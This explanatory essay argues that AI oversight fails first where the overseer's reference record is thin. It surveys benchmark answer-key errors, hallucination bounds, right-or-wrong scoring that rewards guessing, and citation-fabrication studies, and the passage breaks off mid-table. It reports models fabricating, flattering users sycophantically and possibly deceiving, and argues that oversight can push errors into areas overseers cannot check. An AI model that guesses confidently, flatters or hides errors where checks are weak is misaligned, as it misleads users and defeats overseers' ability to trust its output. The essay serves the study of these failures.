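# Why oversight of AI fails first where the overseer's reference record is incomplete

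## What a reference record is and how it can be incomplete

Overseeing an AI system means judging its output in order to train it, test it or decide whether to rely on it. Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then write text in response to requests. A false answer from such a model often reads as smoothly as a true one, so the overseer needs something to compare the answer with.

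An overseer is the person, program or second model that judges a model's output. The overseer's reference record is everything available to check that output against. When a history teacher marks an essay that a pupil wrote with a chatbot, the record is the textbook, the school library and whatever the teacher remembers. For a company testing a model, it may be an answer key or a database. For someone supervising an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), it may be a log of the commands the agent ran.

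Record coverage is the share of a model's claims in some area that the record can settle. If the essay makes twenty claims about the town's past and the teacher can settle fifteen, record coverage is 75 percent. Model coverage is how often the facts of an area appeared in the model's training text. The Battle of Waterloo appears there many thousands of times, while the year the town's mill burned down appears perhaps once, in a scanned newspaper, or not at all.

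The two usually rise and fall together, because the same encyclopaedias, journals and news archives supply both. But they can come apart.

| | The overseer's record settles the claim | The overseer's record does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the training data** | The capital of France, for a reader with an atlas | A private chat log that ended up in the training data and that the overseer has never seen |
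| **Rare or absent in the training data** | Last month's sales in a company database that the overseer holds | The name of a village schoolmaster in 1890, which survives only in an unscanned parish register |

Cases where only the model or only the overseer has the relevant record are useful for working out why a model's report is wrong. If a model invents sales figures that only the overseer has, the model's ignorance is enough to explain the error. Ignorance explains much less when the model misreports a chat log that it can read and the overseer can't. Agents often create this second situation by reading files their users never open, a condition that the formal literature calls partial observation.

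Most tests of factual accuracy use questions whose answers are already on record. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and sorted the pages by how central they are in the encyclopaedia's network of links, as a proxy for how often their content appears in training data. Every question came with an answer, and a check on a subset found only 2.8 percent of those answers wrong. The record was therefore close to complete by construction, and only the model's coverage of the pages varied. A test like this can show that models invent more about obscure pages, but not whether a missing record makes anything worse.

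### Missing, wrong and lagging records

The simplest kind of gap in a reference record is a missing entry, so failing to find something in the record does not prove that it doesn't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers in large scholarly indexes. Some references had no match even in papers that predate ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or because the indexes left out real works. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not judge whether any single reference was invented. They used the rate of unmatched references before language models spread as a baseline and counted only the later excess as invented. Projecting from data up to August, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

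A wrong record is more dangerous because the overseer gets a clear verdict and has no particular reason to doubt it. Usually the grader rejects a right output (a false fail), but if the model makes the same mistake as the record, the grader accepts a wrong one (a false pass). In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with answer keys). The question or its reference answer was defective in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in another 95, and the model had made a real mistake in only 19. One faulty question asked for an energy without specifying a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

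Those proportions do not describe the benchmarks as a whole. For four of the six, the physicists looked only at questions that a leading model had failed on every attempt, and bad answer keys are concentrated among such questions. But bad keys also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some mislabelled questions to errors that later benchmark builders copied unchanged from older datasets.

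A reference record can also go out of date. SelfAware, a test set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and found that between 24 and 64 percent of the answers were out of date by July 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17 to 24 percent of these questions, depending on the benchmark. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues had to build a new record by automated web search. When people checked a sample of it, about one answer in ten did not reflect the evidence found, so these percentages are also approximate.

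### Fabrication, sycophancy and deception

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Hallucination to Scheming* to show that the same sentence can have quite different origins.

The model may have had little information and filled the gap with something plausible. This is fabrication, which means stating specific content that has no basis in training data, supplied documents or events. Alternatively, the training data may have held mixed or negative evidence, but the model agreed with a user who seemed to believe in the supplement because people had rated agreeable answers highly during training. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the evidence supports. A third possibility is that the false belief serves an objective of the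 system, such as keeping the user engaged. This is deception, which *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, defines as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth.

Definitions of deception vary a good deal. Park's survey counts sycophancy as deception. Shi and colleagues also include fabrication, under the name "behavioral deception", because it too leaves people with false beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a stricter test from Ward and colleagues, which has three conditions: the deceiver intentionally causes the other party's decision or action, the other party believes something false, and the deceiver does not believe it. The last condition rules out honest error. A language model's beliefs have to be inferred from its behaviour, which is often the hard part of applying the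 test. But the distinction between honest error and deception is useful because the remedies differ. Shi and colleagues suggest changing training signals and improving confidence calibration when misleading output is a side effect of training, and constraining the system's objectives when it is strategic.

A reference record helps more with some of these problems than with others. Clinical trial data can show that the claim about the supplement is false, but not which of the three processes produced it. If the user had asked for an opinion on a poem, the overseer would have no record of the poem's true quality to compare with the chatbot's praise. A statement that is true but misleading passes any check against a list of facts. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, nine test the omission of relevant facts, and three touch on misleading framing.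 Omission is hard to test because somebody has to specify in advance what the model should mention.

Bang and colleagues distinguish factuality from "hallucination", the popular word for fabrication, which many people use for any false statement by a model. Factuality is correctness against a standard of truth outside the model. Hallucination is inconsistency with what the model had access to, either its training data or the text supplied with the request. They illustrate the difference with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data stops in 2023 might be asked at the end of 2024 where the latest games took place. If it answers Tokyo, it is wrong, since Paris had held the games that summer, but it has not hallucinated, because its answer is consistent with its training data. If it still answers Tokyo when given an article about the Paris games, it contradicts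 the supplied text, which Bang and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the training data, and the supplied text can neither support nor refute it.

An overseer who could search the training data could detect hallucination without any outside record, but few can. Bang and colleagues assume that the training data includes Wikipedia and check answers against Wikipedia, so they still rely on a reference record.

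Their results also show why a hallucination rate means little without its denominator. They report wrong answers as a share of the questions a model attempted, leaving out abstentions, where it declined to answer or said it did not know. On the Wikipedia questions, the rate was 45 percent for GPT-4o and 27 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the Llama model declined 57 percent of the questions and GPT-4o only 4 percent. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were about 43 percent for GPT-4o and 12 percent for the Llama model, a much wider gap.

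### Three claims inside one thesis

The idea that oversight fails first where the reference record is incomplete combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

The frequency claim is that models fabricate, flatter and deceive more often in areas where the record is thin. It would be refuted if experts checked answers in those areas and found no more errors than elsewhere. The detection claim is that overseers catch a smaller share of the failures in those areas. An overseer without a record can still notice that a model contradicts itself, or ask the same question twice and compare the replies, so this claim is not quite true by definition. The incentive claim, the most worrying of the three, is that oversight itself pushes failures into the gaps. Training strengthens whatever the overseer approves. If a wrong answer lowers the score only where the overseer can recognise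 it as wrong, training will remove errors from the covered areas and may leave or even encourage them elsewhere. Testing this claim requires comparing the same model before and after training, in both covered and uncovered areas.

"First" also has two meanings. It can mean first among subjects, since at any given time oversight is worse for answers about parish history than for answers about capital cities. It can also mean first in time, as models improve. Suppose 5 percent of the keys in a benchmark are wrong, and a model's mistakes never match a wrong key. If the model errs on 40 percent of the questions, bad keys account for about 7 percent of the marks against it, and the benchmark is still a decent guide. If it errs on 2 percent, bad keys account for about 71 percent, and the same benchmark no longer reliably separates good answers from bad ones.

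When a record leaves out some subjects, an overseer can underestimate the error rate. Suppose the record covers 8,000 of 10,000 answers. If 4 percent of those are wrong, and 30 percent of the other 2,000 are wrong, there are 320 errors in the first group and 600 in the second. An overseer who reports the error rate among the answers that can be checked will report 4 percent, but the true rate is 920 in 10,000, or 9.2 percent. About two thirds of the errors are in the fifth of the answers that the overseer could not check.

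In general, if the record covers a share *c* of the answers, and the error rates are *a* among covered answers and *b* among uncovered ones, the true rate is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. The overseer's reported rate is too low by (1 − *c*)(*b* − *a*), which in this case is 0.2 × 0.26, or 5.2 percentage points. The gap is zero if coverage is complete or the two error rates are equal. The example therefore depends on errors being more frequent among uncovered answers, and the 30 percent is an assumption.

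Improving the system can make the report more misleading. If the developers halve the error rate on covered answers to 2 percent and change nothing else, the reported rate also halves, but the true rate falls only from 9.2 to 7.6 percent. Until experts check a sample of the uncovered answers, an overseer who knows nothing about them can say only that the original true rate was between 3.2 and 23.2 percent.

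### Why the famous failures come from well-indexed subjects

There is an opposite trap. Someone who collects known failures, and sees where they cluster, will mostly learn where the records are good.

Invented court citations are probably the best-known failure of language models. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since 2025. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November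 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Invented court cases are among the easiest fabrications to expose, so their discovery doesn't show that models are unusually bad at law. Courts publish their decisions, each with a standard citation, and opposing counsel has a strong motive to look them up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that matches the citations in a brief against more than 18 million on file and flags any it cannot find.

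A case enters the database only after somebody has noticed the hallucinated material. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and leaves out mere allegations. The count therefore depends on how often models invent citations, how often people file them and how often courts spot them. Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. A separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, and reached 100 entries in October 2026. Its compiler warns against using it to compare error rates between groups of litigants, and comparing countries by their case counts would be no safer.

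Other legal errors are harder to catch, and Hicks describes what catching each one requires. It takes a careful reader to notice that a real case does not support the point it is cited for. Finding out that a later court has overturned a case requires a citator, a service that tracks whether decisions still stand, and the commercial ones require a subscription. Recognizing a concession that subtly hurts the client requires a lawyer who knows both the client and the case. No public index contains that knowledge, and nobody keeps a well-known count of such concessions.

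This makes the recent drop in the database's case count hard to interpret. Robert reports that the count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doubts that hallucination in filings is a major problem. That may well be right about invented citations, but the count would also fall if models were instead making mistakes that no citation lookup can find. The database can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

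Scientific references are a similar case. Zhao and colleagues chose them because a cited work either exists or does not, and they call science arguably the best-case domain for detecting and removing hallucinated material. They infer that less structured fields are probably worse off, which is plausible, but they did not measure any. They found that a good record achieves little when nobody consults it. They followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and about 85 percent of the invented references were still in the published versions.

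## Why language models invent facts they have rarely seen

A language model can invent facts even if its training text contains no false sentences. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions.

Pretraining works well for facts that follow a pattern. A model that has seen enough sums can work out new ones, and it rarely misspells a common word. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts without a pattern arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's.

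### The once-seen-fact bound

To work out how often a base model must get such facts wrong, Kalai and Vempala used a method for estimating how much one has not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species. If we remove one sighting at random and treat it as the next bird, there is a 20% chance that its species is missing from the rest of the log. So the birdwatcher should expect about a fifth of future sightings to be of new species.

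The same reasoning applies to training text. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same sources would give birthdays that the text does not contain.

The next step assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. A calibrated base model produces each kind of statement about as often as it appears in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards this, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could predict text better by rescaling them. About 20 percent of a calibrated model's birthday statements will therefore be about birthdays absent from its training data. The model has learned what such a statement looks like, but 364 of the 365 possible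 dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 20 percent will be false.

The proof uses the birthdays seen once only to estimate how many are missing from the training data. It does not show that the model gets the once-seen birthdays wrong, and in principle the model could memorise them all.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply that they don't know. They published a revised version in the journal Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In their setting, with at least 99 percent probability,

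error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are facts seen only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibrated.

If a training set has a billion birthday examples, 20 percent of them seen only once, a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 18.9 percent of birthday questions. With 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point. The floor can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs on no more than about 20 percent. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing *N* exceeds 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and guarantees no errors. If *δ* is 0.1, the floor for a billion examples drops from 18.9 to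 8.9 percent.

The proof also assumes that the training data is free of errors, that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that users ask about the same people in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, with its mistakes and its many ways of phrasing a fact, to produce more errors than the bound requires. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some features of the real world could lower the minimum, such as the predictability of a person who eats the same lunch every day. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, but the coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that they relied only on the relationship's general direction. The 20 percent is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not as a prediction of a commercial chatbot's error rate.

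The bound also fails to explain the best-known fabrications, which are invented references. Published works appear on authors' web pages, in CVs, in library indexes and in other works' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models do so because a neural network stores information less reliably than a database of titles. A model can also make errors because it represents a problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because models receive text in chunks of several letters. Rarity in the training text is therefore one of several causes of fabrication.

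### Why guessing beats abstaining

When a model doesn't know a date, it may state one anyway instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues trace this to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random can expect to gain about 2.7 points while making about 997 false statements.

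Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an answer of "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications.

The effect on rankings can be large. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Share of all questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
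| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Abstained | 2.6% | 63.2% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Subtracting points for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the examiner chooses. The expected score for answering is

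*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to the stakes. In February 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. In nearly all cases the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better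 by declining every question.

They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent of all questions under ordinary scoring, with no rule stated. It also cut its right answers from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

That establishes an incentive, but not how much of today's fabrication it causes. Developers don't choose models on accuracy alone, and Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, despite years of right-or-wrong scoring. The four models' negative scores also suggest another problem, which is that something in a model often produces an answer even when the model has good reason to abstain.

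### How a model decides whether to answer

In 2025, two groups of interpretability researchers, Ferrando and colleagues and a team at Anthropic, described part of how a model decides whether to answer. They found features, which are recurring patterns of numerical activity inside the model, that mark a person or thing as known. According to their account, an assistant declines to answer by default, and these features suppress the refusal.

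This would make models most likely to invent facts about people whose names are half-familiar. The refusal stays in place for a wholly unfamiliar name, and although it goes away for a famous one, the model then has the facts to answer. A half-familiar name might belong to a minor politician who appears in hundreds of committee lists but whose birthday appears only once, in a local paper. The name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model never learned the date. The refusal seems to depend too much on recognising the name, which doesn't require knowing the particular fact.

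Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the related problem of why models answer even when their internal activity carries signs that a question is unanswerable. They tested ten fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible opening. The researchers subtracted the score of the strongest opening for an abstention, such as "I don't know", from that of the strongest opening for an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

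The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried relevant information. But it still favoured answering 27 percent of them on average across the models, ranging from 11 percent in one Qwen model to 41 percent in one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues identified the parts of each model that most affected the margin, typically about 5 percent of its components. Those in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, while those in the later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

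A small separate program trained to read those parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. This suggests that models sometimes fabricate because they fail to use information they already have. The evidence is indirect for rare facts, however, because none of the test questions asked for a real but obscure fact, such as a little-known birthday. The questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary passage.

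### Post-training can make wrong answers more confident

Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training tends to make them less so. Kalai and Vempala consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for fewer hallucinations, and point to GPT-4, which was less well calibrated after post-training. But a model can become less calibrated either by abstaining more or by becoming overconfident, and only abstaining more reduces fabrication.

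In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that post-trained language models made far more confident factual errors than their base models. They tested five base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95 percent per token (a word or part of a word). The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors (0.2 to 0.5 percent of all questions). The post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061 (2.5 to 9.3 percent), an increase of 10 to 35 times. Overall accuracy also fell, from 52.3 to 41.6 percent in Mistral-7B.

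Part of the increase came from the chat format in which people normally use post-trained models. When Huang and colleagues gave three of these models the same bare prompts as the base models, near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base versions. Every comparison shows an increase, but its size is uncertain because the paper's counts differ between comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main results and 10-fold in the test of chat formats.

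Among the questions with popularity data, near-certain errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This fits the idea that half-familiar names are risky. However, page views are only a rough guide to what a model has seen, and Huang and colleagues did not look for known-entity features.

Their results also cast doubt on one of the few checks available to an overseer with no reference record, which is to ask again and see whether the answer changes. They sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a near-certain error, and 68.4 percent of the errors were stable, with the same invented name recurring. They also tested a measure of how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one 78 percent of the time for base models but only 51 percent for post-trained ones,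 which is close to chance.

Asking twice worked much better in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, where it removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but only about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. So repetition can still catch fabrications in some larger models, but an overseer can't assume an answer is true because the model repeats it.

Post-training can be made less harmful. Huang and colleagues modified a common method for training a model to prefer some answers over others. Their version limits how far training can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. In Mistral-7B, it led to up to 35.3 percent fewer errors made with near certainty than the standard method.

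### Wrong answers about well-covered subjects

Some errors occur even though the model has learned the relevant fact. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, give the example of a question that asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text links Warner Bros. more strongly to Clapton, and that this link outweighs the condition that rules him out.

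To test the idea, the researchers removed keywords from questions about scientists and measured how the model's preference between two candidate answers shifted. In questions the model got wrong, 19.3 percent of keyword pairs pushed the model towards opposite answers, compared with 13.7 percent in questions it got right. The difference is modest, and strong associations were about equally common in both groups. Errors seem to depend on whether the misleading association outweighs the others.

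In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues tested the effect of frequency directly. They invented 50 pairs of people and gave three existing models further training on facts about them. Both people in a pair shared a fact, but one appeared with it more often, and the researchers varied the size of this imbalance. As the imbalance grew, all three models more strongly favoured the person who had appeared with the fact more often. The effect was about nine times as large in the Ministral model as in the Llama model.

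A language model can make factual errors when its coverage is uneven as well as when it is low. It may confuse a lesser-known scientist with a famous colleague who had a similar career, even if it has learned the correct facts about both.

### Abstention, search and the overseer's record

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies only to calibrated models, though their paper's title is easy to misread as saying that all language models must hallucinate. A model that abstains on every unseen birthday is not calibrated in the required sense, because abstentions are far more common in its output than in its training text. In the earlier example, *δ* would rise to about 0.2 and cancel the 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues describe the extreme case of a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little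 use for most questions.

Search can supply a missing fact when the user asks for it, but only if the model uses it and the search succeeds. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for (one answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain). None searched the web, either because they couldn't or because they didn't use the option, and all three gave wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Some facts are in no searchable source, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that certain questions will remain unanswerable whatever a model's size or search abilities. When a search fails, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

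All of this concerns the model's training data. The bound has no term for what the overseer can check, so it supports the frequency claim only to the extent that the overseer's record and the training data cover the same facts.

The overseer in the scoring argument has a complete answer key, but still encourages guessing by treating errors and abstentions alike. Penalising errors removes that encouragement only if the overseer can recognise them. The village schoolmaster's name survives in one unscanned register, and an overseer without that register can't tell when to subtract the 3 points.

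## How fabrication rates change with how well a subject is documented

If models tend to invent facts they have rarely seen, as the once-seen-fact bound suggests, they should make more mistakes about obscure subjects, and early studies found that they do. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rose with the count. Few developers publish their training data, so Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article as a stand-in for that count. *WildHallucinations* (2024) looked at longer answers and found more fabrication about subjects that have no Wikipedia page.

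### Different errors about famous and obscure subjects

Popularity also affects what kind of mistake a model makes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two small open models 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts in the database Wikidata. A typical one names a person and stops just before the city of birth.

Some wrong answers have little to do with the person named. A model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, because Portland is a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination. In an associated hallucination, the model uses something it has learned about the subject, but wrongly. It may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text so often mentions Obama and Chicago together. (Obama was born in Honolulu.)

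To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. Then they sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, the least and most popular groups looked like this:

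| Share of answers | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, unassociated | 94% | 34% |
| Wrong, associated | 1% | 14% |

The overall error rate fell from 95 to 48 percent, but associated errors rose from about 1 percent to about 29 percent of all errors.

A chatbot would probably invent birthplaces for fewer than 94 percent of obscure people, since an unfinished sentence is more likely to elicit the name of a city than a statement that the birthplace is unknown. The split between the two kinds of error also depends on the threshold, which is fairly strict, since many right answers would not reach it either.

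Unassociated errors are much easier for an overseer to detect from a model's internal activity than associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained small classifiers on this activity in LLaMA. Given one right answer and one error, the classifiers picked out the error 91 to 93 percent of the time when it was unassociated, but only 58 to 69 percent when it was associated, where guessing would give 50. Training LLaMA to decline questions that led to errors also carried over to new questions better for unassociated errors. After training on those, it declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5 percent of the questions it had been answering correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33 percent of new ones.

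So these internal warning signs work best on obscure subjects, where the overseer's own record is likely to be thinnest. Errors about famous people are harder to detect from inside the model, but anyone with an encyclopaedia can check the facts. The two kinds of check would complement each other if the same pattern held for commercial chatbots. Cheang and colleagues could not test those because the method requires access to a model's internal activity.

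### Real sources, invented contents

A famous subject can have many details that hardly anyone writes about. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, with extra weight on less common types. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children.

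An automatic check first compared the overview with the subject's Wikipedia description to see whether the model was describing the right thing. Excluding abstentions, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed this check in 54.75 percent of their answers, and large proprietary models failed it in 11.91 percent. A second check covered the three requested facts in the answers that had passed. The gap was smaller here, with error rates of about 52 percent for the smaller models and about 27 percent for the larger ones. The second check overstates fabrication because it counts missing facts as wrong. Still, the larger models usually described the right subject but often got a detail wrong.

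The same pattern appears when models cite sources. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions: 250 on law, including past bar exam problems, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another language model wrote a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three answers. The researchers told the models to cite a source for each factual claim.

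The judge is also a language model, and it works in several steps:

1. It extracts claims that attach a specific statement to a specific source.
2. It searches the web for evidence, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough.
3. It opens the pages it has found, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether the source supports the statement.

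A claim counts as a hallucination if the source it cites does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind the SimpleQA benchmark but wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages, functions or function arguments that do not exist. The programming rates are therefore shares of answers, while the other rates are shares of the sampled claims that the judge could check.

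| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search was the best of the systems tested, all from the second half of 2025. Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law, and Opus did slightly worse at programming with search.

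Most of the remaining errors were in what the models said about their sources. On the research questions, 7.0 percent of claims from Opus with search had a faulty reference, while 29.5 percent had content the source did not support. For GPT-5.2 with search, the figures were 6.4 and 51.6 percent. An overseer who had a complete index of titles but could not read the texts would therefore have missed about three quarters of Opus's hallucinations and nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's.

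Fan and colleagues suggest that this reflects what is on the web, where a paper's title may appear many times but its detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself. Many papers are also available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus, which relied more on encyclopaedic pages, and this difference probably explains part of the gap between them.

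These rates include true statements with the wrong source, because the judge rejects a claim if the source supports only part of it or if any detail of a legal citation is wrong. To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking a little over 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with the students on 87.9 percent of decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. An older automatic checker that reads only search snippets agreed with the students on 81.8 percent. These agreement figures come from a single subject area, and the judge may do better or worse in law or medicine.

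The programming questions allow a rough comparison by popularity, because there is far more public code in Python than in Elixir. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model invented something in 48.7 percent of its Python answers and 82.7 percent of its Elixir answers. The gap was much smaller for Opus 4.5 without search, at 20.0 percent for Python and 23.3 percent for Elixir. Better documentation may not be the whole reason for these differences, because Python has so many packages that a request for five libraries that do some narrow job is more likely to have five real answers.

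### What a model does when it does not know

How often a model fabricates depends on how much it doesn't know and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and come from academic and industry sources.

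Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, rather than by the total number of questions. A model that gets 60 questions right out of 100, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 10 in 40, or 25 percent. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

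A very accurate model can still have a high hallucination rate. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an update that removed questions that had become too easy. It answered 68 percent correctly, but its net score was only 46, so about 22 percent of its answers must have been wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, so it must have answered about 59 percent correctly and about 5 percent wrongly.

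| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
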